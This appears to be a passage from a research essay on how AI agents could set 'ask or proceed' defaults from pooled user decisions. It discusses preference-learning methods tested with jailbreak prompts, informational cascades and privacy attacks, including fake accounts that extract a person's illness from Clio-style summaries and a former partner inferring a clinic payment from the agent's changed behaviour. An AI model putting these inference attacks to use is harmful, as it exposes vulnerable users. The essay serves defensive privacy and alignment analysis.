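Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each option instead of one. A wide range suggests people disagree for reasons missing from the model's data. The company can then judge an option by the low end of its range, which makes the model avoid options that some people may strongly dislike.

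The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset of chatbot answers. Half of the ratings came from people who chose the more helpful answer, and half from people who chose the less harmful one. The model wasn't given the instruction each rater had followed, so that instruction was the hidden context. They then used "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

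| Training data and method | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, normal distribution, judged by its low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, free-form distribution, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version nearly halved the ordinary combined model's failures but was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. This improvement required the cautious rule as well as a predicted distribution. Without the rule, both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did, at 30.5% and 32.1%.

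The models also detected the hidden context. The statistic r² estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves rather than from hidden differences. For the normal-distribution model, it was 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate datasets and 0.53 on the combined one. A company could use the same statistic to find kinds of action where a single default is unlikely to suit everyone. But the raters in this test differed in their instructions, and most differences between people are less clear-cut.

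The low end of the range of predicted scores is also a crude guide to when an agent should ask. The researchers used the 1st percentile, the score that only 1% of predictions fall below. If 1.5% of users would lose 5 from an action, the expected loss is under 0.08 per user, but under this rule the agent would ask everyone, and each user would lose 1 by being asked. If 0.5% would lose 1,000, the expected loss is 5 per user, but the agent would not ask because fewer than 1% of users are affected.

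### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first showed how quickly a pooled model becomes less accurate for a minority as the minority shrinks. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes in answers. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. That fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large.

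One method sorts users into groups by their choices, fits a preference model to each group, and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. On one pair of groups, its answers beat the original chatbot's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A chatbot trained on pooled data with a ten-to-one majority scored 55.1% and 45.1%. Across three such pairs, the method's score for the larger group was at most about one percentage point below that of any pooled version.

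The majority lost little partly because one answer can often please both groups, for example by being cheerful and short. But an agent either asks or doesn't, so protecting the minority means interrupting the majority. The method also doesn't account for the size of the group it protects. If one user in 1,000 would lose 50, the expected loss is 0.05 per user, but the agent would still ask all 1,000.

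Small groups are also hard to learn about. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025, *SharedRep-RLHF*) repeated one of the experiments with smaller minorities and found that the method needed a minority share of about 20% to approach equal results. Their alternative uses everyone's data to learn the traits that all groups share, and each group's own data only to learn how much weight that group gives each trait. This resembles partial pooling applied to groups, and it improved the win rate by up to 20%.

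### Different rules for different groups

A company can avoid much of the conflict by giving groups different defaults. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for groups that overlap, as when a user is both a business owner and a screen-reader user. The method learns one policy that accounts for all of a user's groups, with a guarantee for each. It was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person as training data. For the worst-served group, the best single coffee would have been 1.08 times as good as what the method delivered, compared with 1.28 times for a method that ignored groups. Every group did better than under the method that ignored groups, so the majority was no worse off.

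However, the company must define the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. Someone hiding from a former partner may have good reason not to say so. Inferring groups from users' choices is also difficult. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two options can't identify hidden types of people, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary.

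In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the need for group labels once the model is in use. They trained a specialist model for each group, then trained a single model to reproduce each specialist's judgements on that group's data. The table gives the accuracy of several models at predicting which of two chatbot answers a user prefers. Minorities made up 15% of users in both datasets.

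| Model | Minority, first dataset | Majority, first dataset | Minority, second dataset | Majority, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalized | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist used for everyone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

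Giving minority data extra weight lowered the majority's score by two points on the second dataset and didn't affect it on the first. PAFO helped the minority more than this reweighting did, with essentially no loss for the majority, but the minority's own specialist model still served them far better. Two other personalized models did worse than the pooled model for the first dataset's minority, so personalization doesn't always help. PAFO also relies on each user's identity and past choices, so it wouldn't solve the cold-start problem for new users.

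### Learning from each person

An agent can also keep a separate memory for each user. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an agent that asks the user when a request is unclear and its memory contains nothing relevant, and updates the memory when the user corrects it afterwards. One user's answers don't affect another user's agent, so the majority's preferences can't override a minority's.

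The tests used 20 simulated shoppers and 40 simulated users of a household and office robot, whose preferences were deliberately unusual. After a learning period, the robot using the full method chose correctly 70.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% when it learned only from corrections, 54.1% when it learned only by asking, and 32.3% with no memory. Shopping was harder, and the full method reached only 41.3%.

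The researchers then changed the users' preferences. After another learning period, the robot that learned only by asking was right 35.7% of the time, worse than the 44.8% it scored with no memory. It had stopped asking because it relied on the preferences it had already learned. When it also learned from corrections, it was right 68.8% of the time. Corrections come after a mistake, which is fine when a robot brings the wrong drink but not when an agent sends a contract to a stranger. The simulated users also gave reliable feedback, whereas real users often click "approve" without reading.

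The next table applies the main approaches to the 80/20 example and gives the average cost per action.

| Approach | Majority user | Minority user | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead, following the vote | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Ask everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate groups, everyone placed correctly | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Separate groups, 90% placed correctly | 0.1 | 5.9 | 1.26 |
| Ask each user once and remember, over 20 actions | 0.05 | 1 | 0.24 |

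The cautious distributional rule and the worst-off-group rule would both make the agent ask everyone here. Separate defaults for each group do better only if the company places more than about 92% of users correctly, because misplacing a minority user does so much harm. Asking each user once and remembering her answer works nearly as well as perfect grouping and needs no group labels, but only if she reads the question and her answer applies to later actions. It also means the agent asks each new user first, even when most people would approve.

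### How a default changes the next round of data

Each of these remedies assumes that the records show what people want, but once a company has set a default, the records partly show how people respond to it. Suppose 10% of users object to one kind of routine reply, which is above the 6% break-even, so the agent asks. The company adds a note to the question saying that most users allow it, and 60% of users now accept the suggestion without thinking. The recorded objection rate falls to 0.4 × 10% = 4%, so the company concludes that the agent needn't ask. The agent stops asking, so the records gain no new refusals that could reveal the mistake.

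Goecks, Edwards and Mynatt (2009), in *Challenges in Supporting End-User Privacy and Security Management with Social Navigation*, observed the first step of this process in their browser add-on, Acumen. It showed how many other users had allowed or blocked each website's cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors. Users could also set it to block a site's cookies automatically once a chosen percentage of people had blocked them. Nine people used Acumen for six weeks, visited more than 2,650 websites and blocked cookies from 85 of them. Six of the nine said they had blocked a site's cookies solely or largely because others had.

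Acumen then counted each copied choice as another vote. Economists call the result an informational cascade, in which people set aside their own judgement and follow those before them. Suppose each person's own judgement is right 66% of the time. The first two people will both be wrong about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34). A third person who sees two matching choices has reason to copy them even if she disagrees, and a fourth person then sees three matching choices. In laboratory experiments that Goecks and colleagues cite, cascades formed about 80% of the time when they were possible.

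Nine users are too few to show how often this would happen in a large product. Following others also wasn't always a mistake. Acumen's users generally made good decisions about cookies that were clearly harmless or clearly bad, but the community's choices helped them less when they had to trade privacy against convenience. Goecks and colleagues distinguish questions with the same right answer for everyone, such as whether a program is malicious, from questions of personal preference. By that distinction, other users' records are a better guide to whether a seller is fraudulent than to whether this user minds a final sale.

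They suggest two ways to keep copied choices out of the data. An interface could offer a "go with the community decision" button and leave those clicks out of the count. Or it could record the user's own answer before showing what others chose, then let her change her mind. They tested neither, and the second would make each question take longer. Their later firewall tool, Bonfire, let people add short labels that could explain why they had blocked a program. An agent's users could add similar labels when they intervene, which would help others judge whether the reason applied to them.

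### Very active and fake accounts

A few accounts can also dominate the records. If 1,000 users make ten decisions each and ten businesses make 1,000 each, the businesses supply half the data. Counting each account once for each kind of action would prevent this. Part of Acumen's display instead labelled the most active 20% of users as "experts". Three of the nine participants doubted that these people knew more than anyone else.

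Fake accounts are harder to handle. A seller could create hundreds that approve every purchase from its own shop. Goecks and colleagues describe research on limiting the influence of users whose past ratings proved inaccurate. That could work for spotting fraud, where ratings can eventually be checked against the facts. With personal preferences, the only check is whether someone agrees with other users, so the same method would also reduce the influence of honest people with unusual needs.

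## What pooled records can reveal about one person

Fake accounts can distort a pool of records, and they can also help someone find out what a real user did. Sometimes an outsider can find this out just by watching the pooled results change. In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues inferred what individual people had bought, read and answered on real websites. They used recommendations that any visitor could see, such as Amazon's lists of what else a product's buyers had bought.

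The inference starts from a few things the observer already knows about a person, perhaps from her public reviews. Suppose she has reviewed five obscure books, and a sixth book climbs the lists of related titles for all five on the same day. Few people own all five, so she has probably just added the sixth. Lists for bestsellers are much less useful, because thousands of readers affect them.

| System | Test | Result |
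|---|---|---|
| Hunch, which based recommendations on personal questions | 5 volunteers, with 15 answers known and 5 hidden for each | A third of the hidden answers inferred, with no errors |
| LibraryThing, a book catalogue | 3 very active users, with 200 known books each | 6 inferences per user at 90% accuracy, or 58 at 50% |
| Last.fm, a music service | 9 users, with 500 known tracks each | For one user, 27 correct inferences at 51% accuracy |
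| Simulated recommender using Netflix ratings | 10,000 users, with half of each user's ratings public | 4.5% of active users' ratings in one month inferred at 90% accuracy |

Amazon doesn't publish purchase records, so the researchers could confirm an inferred purchase only if the customer later reviewed the item. They describe three such cases.

This kind of inference differs from predicting what someone will probably like. With simulated Hunch users, the method got about 74% of the hidden answers right, compared with 34% for a predictor that used the same known answers. It works best when someone does something unusual, because fewer other people could have caused the change. The users whose behavior a pooled model predicts worst may therefore be the easiest to expose.

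The tests involved few real users, and the observer had to know a lot about each of them. People were generally safer on large sites, where one person's choices had less effect.

### When a default changes

An escalation history can be more sensitive than a reading list. It might show that someone stopped a payment to a clinic or a message to a lawyer, and therefore that she had dealings with them. A default reveals less than a ranked list because it only shows whether the agent asks or goes ahead, but anyone can observe it by opening a new account.

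Suppose an agent asks before making a type of payment if more than 20% of the users whose agents attempted it have halted it. Eleven users' agents have attempted to pay a particular clinic, and two of those users (18%) halted the payment, so the agent pays without asking. A twelfth user then halts hers, which raises the rate to 25%, and the agent starts asking. Her former partner knows that the clinic billed her that week. If he tried to pay the clinic from a new account before and after she halted her payment, he could infer from the agent's change in behavior that she had done so.

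He might be wrong, because another patient could have caused the change. A sensible company also wouldn't set a default for a single clinic, but a model trained on detailed records may learn to treat one clinic differently without anyone intending it to.

Matching new users to similar ones gives an attacker a more direct way to learn about one person. Calandrino and colleagues describe how someone could set up several fake accounts that copy a person's known choices. The system then treats that person as the real user most similar to the fake accounts, so anything new it recommends to them probably comes from that person's record. They estimated that about eight known choices would be enough among hundreds of thousands of users, though they didn't test this. An agent that took its defaults from the few most similar users would have the same weakness.

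### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It can succeed because models often fit the examples they trained on better than new ones. If the record is "this user refused to pay this clinic", confirming that the model trained on it reveals the refusal.

In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an attack on several signals at once, including a model's confidence and its error. The attack clearly beat older methods on data about music, films, books and web bookmarks.

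Records can also leak from a prompt. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied recommenders that put people's past choices in the language model's prompt. They concluded that outsiders could realistically detect whether a particular person's information was in the prompt. A company therefore wouldn't solve the problem by moving other users' decisions from the training data to the agent's prompt.

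Models trained on people's preferences can also reveal which examples they were trained on. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports an attack on three language models trained on about 14,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. The attack ranked a real training example above one the model had never seen between 65% and 74% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but too low to be sure about most individuals.

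### Leaving out small groups

A common defence is to publish only summaries of large groups. Anthropic's Clio, a 2024 system for studying how people use Claude, works this way. One language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to omit identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries and drops small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. A second model describes each remaining group, and a third checks the description for personal information.

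A minimum group size doesn't stop anyone from comparing two releases. With a minimum of ten users, the company in the clinic example could publish both "2 of 11" and "3 of 12", and the difference would reveal that the last user added had halted the agent.

Fake accounts also weaken this defence because they can make a group look large when it contains only one real person. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations. An outsider who knew a little about someone could sometimes get the system to reveal that person's illness by adding conversations of their own. The model that checked for personal information didn't reliably catch the leaks.

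Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described safeguards it was exploring. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that gives outside researchers access to the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that independent testers had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider researchers or their acquaintances planting conversations. OpenAI sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only totals covering at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues expect fixed categories to leak less than free-form descriptions, but fake accounts could inflate those totals too.

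### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the effect of one person's data whatever else an outsider knows. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in E] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, one person's record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. If the former partner thought there was a 50% chance that the user had halted her payment, seeing the result could raise that to at most 73%. At ε = 4 the limit would be 98%, which is little protection in the worst case.

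The preference-training study shows how weak ε = 4 can be. Adding noise during training at that level lowered the attack's scores only slightly, to between 62% and 70%. The attack did no better than guessing when the researchers instead trained the models on artificial comparisons generated from the real ones with a differentially private method. But it also failed when they generated them without any noise, so the protection against this attack seems to have come from replacing the original text rather than from differential privacy.

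If each user changes a simple count by at most 1, the company need only add noise from a Laplace distribution, in which a value x has density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). At ε = 1, the noise is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time.

| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Users who halted it | 2,000 of 10,000 | 3 of 12 |
| True halt rate | 20% | 25% |
| Noisy count, 95% of the time | 1,997 to 2,003 | 0 to 6 |
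| Noisy halt rate | 19.97% to 20.03% | 0% to 50% |

The noise makes no practical difference to the common action. For the rare one, the noise could make it seem that nobody objects or that half of users do. The table assumes that the number of users who faced the action is public. If that number were private, the company would have to add noise to the 12 as well.

A new user most needs a good default for rare, serious actions, since a single mistake may do her a lot of harm. Both privacy and small samples make that default hard to set. Even an exact count of 3 in 12 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

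Protecting privacy is much less of a hindrance once many people have faced an action. If the company saw only a noisy count of objections (ε = 1) and that count was zero or below, it would need about 1,170 users instead of 960 to justify emailing the contract without asking. But even if nobody had objected, the noisy count would be above zero half the time, and the company would then need more users.

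### Many counts, many updates

Privacy losses add up, so a company that published the same count every month at ε = 1 would reach a total ε of 12 in a year. A user can also appear in many counts at once. If each user could affect 50 counts and the company wanted a total ε of 1, the noise on each count would be 50 times as large, or up to about 150 in either direction. The common action's halt rate would then come out between 18.5% and 21.5%, which is still usable, but the noise would completely hide the 3 halts in 12.

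The company must also decide what the guarantee covers. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect only a person's choice between two answers, reasoning that the answers are often public. In an agent's records, however, the attempted payment to the clinic is as sensitive as the refusal. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) protects the whole record, which suits agents better. Even that may not adequately protect someone who halts 40 payments, because each halt is a separate record.

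*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to a system like Clio. It adds noise when it forms groups, checks their sizes and counts keywords from a fixed list. A language model then writes each description from the keywords alone. The researchers compared Urania's results with those of a version without formal privacy. As they strengthened the privacy protection by lowering ε from 10 to 2 for the grouping and from 5 to 1 for the keywords, the share of topics Urania recovered fell from 72% to 8%.

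A language model that compared individual summaries still preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. A company that checked only the quality of its summaries might therefore not notice that most topics had disappeared. The researchers suspect that the grouping step systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which.

Having far more data helps. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and still described roughly 800 groups. But they dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, so anything as rare as the clinic payments would have been left out. Their guarantee, like the original Urania's, covers a single conversation, not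 everything one user has said.

Annamalai and colleagues found that Urania resisted their attack much better than Clio's privacy checker did, although the protection weakened when they set ε very high.

### Keeping the records on the device

A company can also leave the raw records on users' phones and computers. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own user's records and sends back only the changes to the model, which the company averages. The company never holds a list of halted payments that someone could steal.

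But the changes and the finished default still depend on what each user did. Calandrino and colleagues similarly wrote that earlier methods of hiding people's records from the recommender itself seemed to offer little protection against inferences from its public output. In their paper on Urania, Liu and colleagues suggest combining federated learning with differential privacy.

Randomized response, a survey technique that Warner published in 1965, disguises each answer before it leaves the device. At ε = 1, the device reports the truth with probability t = e / (1 + e), or 73%, and the opposite the rest of the time. Nobody who sees a reported halt can be sure it happened. If a share q of the reports are halts, the company can estimate the true rate as

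(q − (1 − t)) / (2t − 1).

When 2,000 of 10,000 users have halted an action, about 36% of the reports will be halts. The formula converts this back to 20%, give or take 1.9 percentage points. That margin is about 60 times as wide as with Laplace noise, but users don't have to trust the company with their true answers. When 3 of 12 users have halted the action, the margin is about 54 points in either direction, so the estimate is useless.

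If 20% of users objected to calendar entries and the company trained on the disguised reports without correcting them, it would estimate that 36% objected. That is above the 28% break-even, so the agent would ask needlessly. Jiang and colleagues criticise randomized response for causing a similar bias in language-model training. Their alternative randomly changes how much each comparison counts, so that the errors cancel out on average.

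### Legal limits on reuse

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a record of what an identifiable user halted is personal data. The principle of purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b) requires companies to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids later uses incompatible with them. Stopping a payment is one purpose for logging a halt, and setting other users' defaults is another. The company must either specify the second purpose when it collects the data or be able to show that it is compatible with the first.

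Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the purposes, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. A payment to a clinic may reveal something about the user's health. Article 9 prohibits using health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, reusing personal data for statistics is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected, provided there are suitable safeguards. But under Recital 162, statistical results are aggregate data that are not used to support decisions about a particular person. A company that uses halt rates to decide when a new user's agent should consult her may therefore be unable to rely on the exception for statistics.

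Article 25(2) of the GDPR requires a company to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each purpose. This limits how much data the company collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. To calculate a halt rate, a company needs the kind of action and the user's response, but not the text of a message to a lawyer or the name of a clinic.

In January 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* calls the ICO the first data-protection regulator to address the topic and notes that the report isn't formal guidance. The compliance company NAVEX quotes the ICO as recommending "a specified purpose for each stage" of an agent's development and use. A summary on Mondaq adds that companies shouldn't define purposes too broadly just because agents can do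 many things. By that standard, "improving our services" would probably be too vague to cover defaults learned from other people's refusals.

The ICO also expects organisations whose agents make decisions about people to let those people contest the decisions and to allow meaningful human intervention. According to Inside Privacy, the stricter duties apply when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A default that skips a question about a rent payment might come close to having such an effect. The ICO opened a consultation on automated decisions on March 31, 2026 (TechRound, 2026).

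### Would broad totals be enough?

A company could avoid much of this risk by keeping only noisy totals for broad categories, such as payments to new payees, and deleting the individual histories. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a system that could produce such totals. It fixes the list of categories before it processes any private records, so an unusual record can't create a category of its own. It also limits how much each user can contribute across all categories and adds noise to the totals. Its privacy guarantee can therefore cover everything a user has done.

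The company would lose very little on a user's first day, when it has to use overall rates anyway. Once it has a decent record of her decisions, other people's probably add little, as Wu and colleagues found. Individual histories might still help in between, when she has made only a few choices.

A more serious problem with broad categories is that they hide exceptions. Suppose 10,000 users have had their agents send routine messages, and 200 of them (2%) objected. Twelve of the messages went to lawyers, and three of those twelve users (25%) objected. The break-even objection rate for a $10 mistake is 6%, so an agent using the overall rate would send every routine message without asking, including a new user's message to her lawyer, where a mistake could cost her far more than $10. Leaving out the messages to lawyers would barely change the overall rate, so nobody would notice the exception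 from that rate alone.

A separate category for lawyers would contain too few records to be useful once noise is added. The company could instead decide in advance that the agent must ask before contacting a lawyer or paying a clinic, based on the harm a mistake could do. Such a rule uses no one's records, so it can't expose anyone.

Totals for common actions can still be precise enough to use. Suppose the company publishes totals for ten broad categories four times a year and limits each user's total ε to 1 for the year. The noise on each total would usually be within 120. With 10,000 users, a true halt rate of 20% would then usually be published as a figure between 18.8% and 21.2%, which is precise enough to compare with the 28% break-even for calendar entries. It would also be precise enough for routine replies to suppliers, unless the true rate was within about one percentage point of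 their 6% break-even.

The same totals would not help with the emailed contract. Its break-even rate of one in 320 works out to about 31 objections among 10,000 users, and noise of up to 120 would hide the difference between 31 and none. The company would need a much larger pool of users before it could let the agent send contracts without asking.
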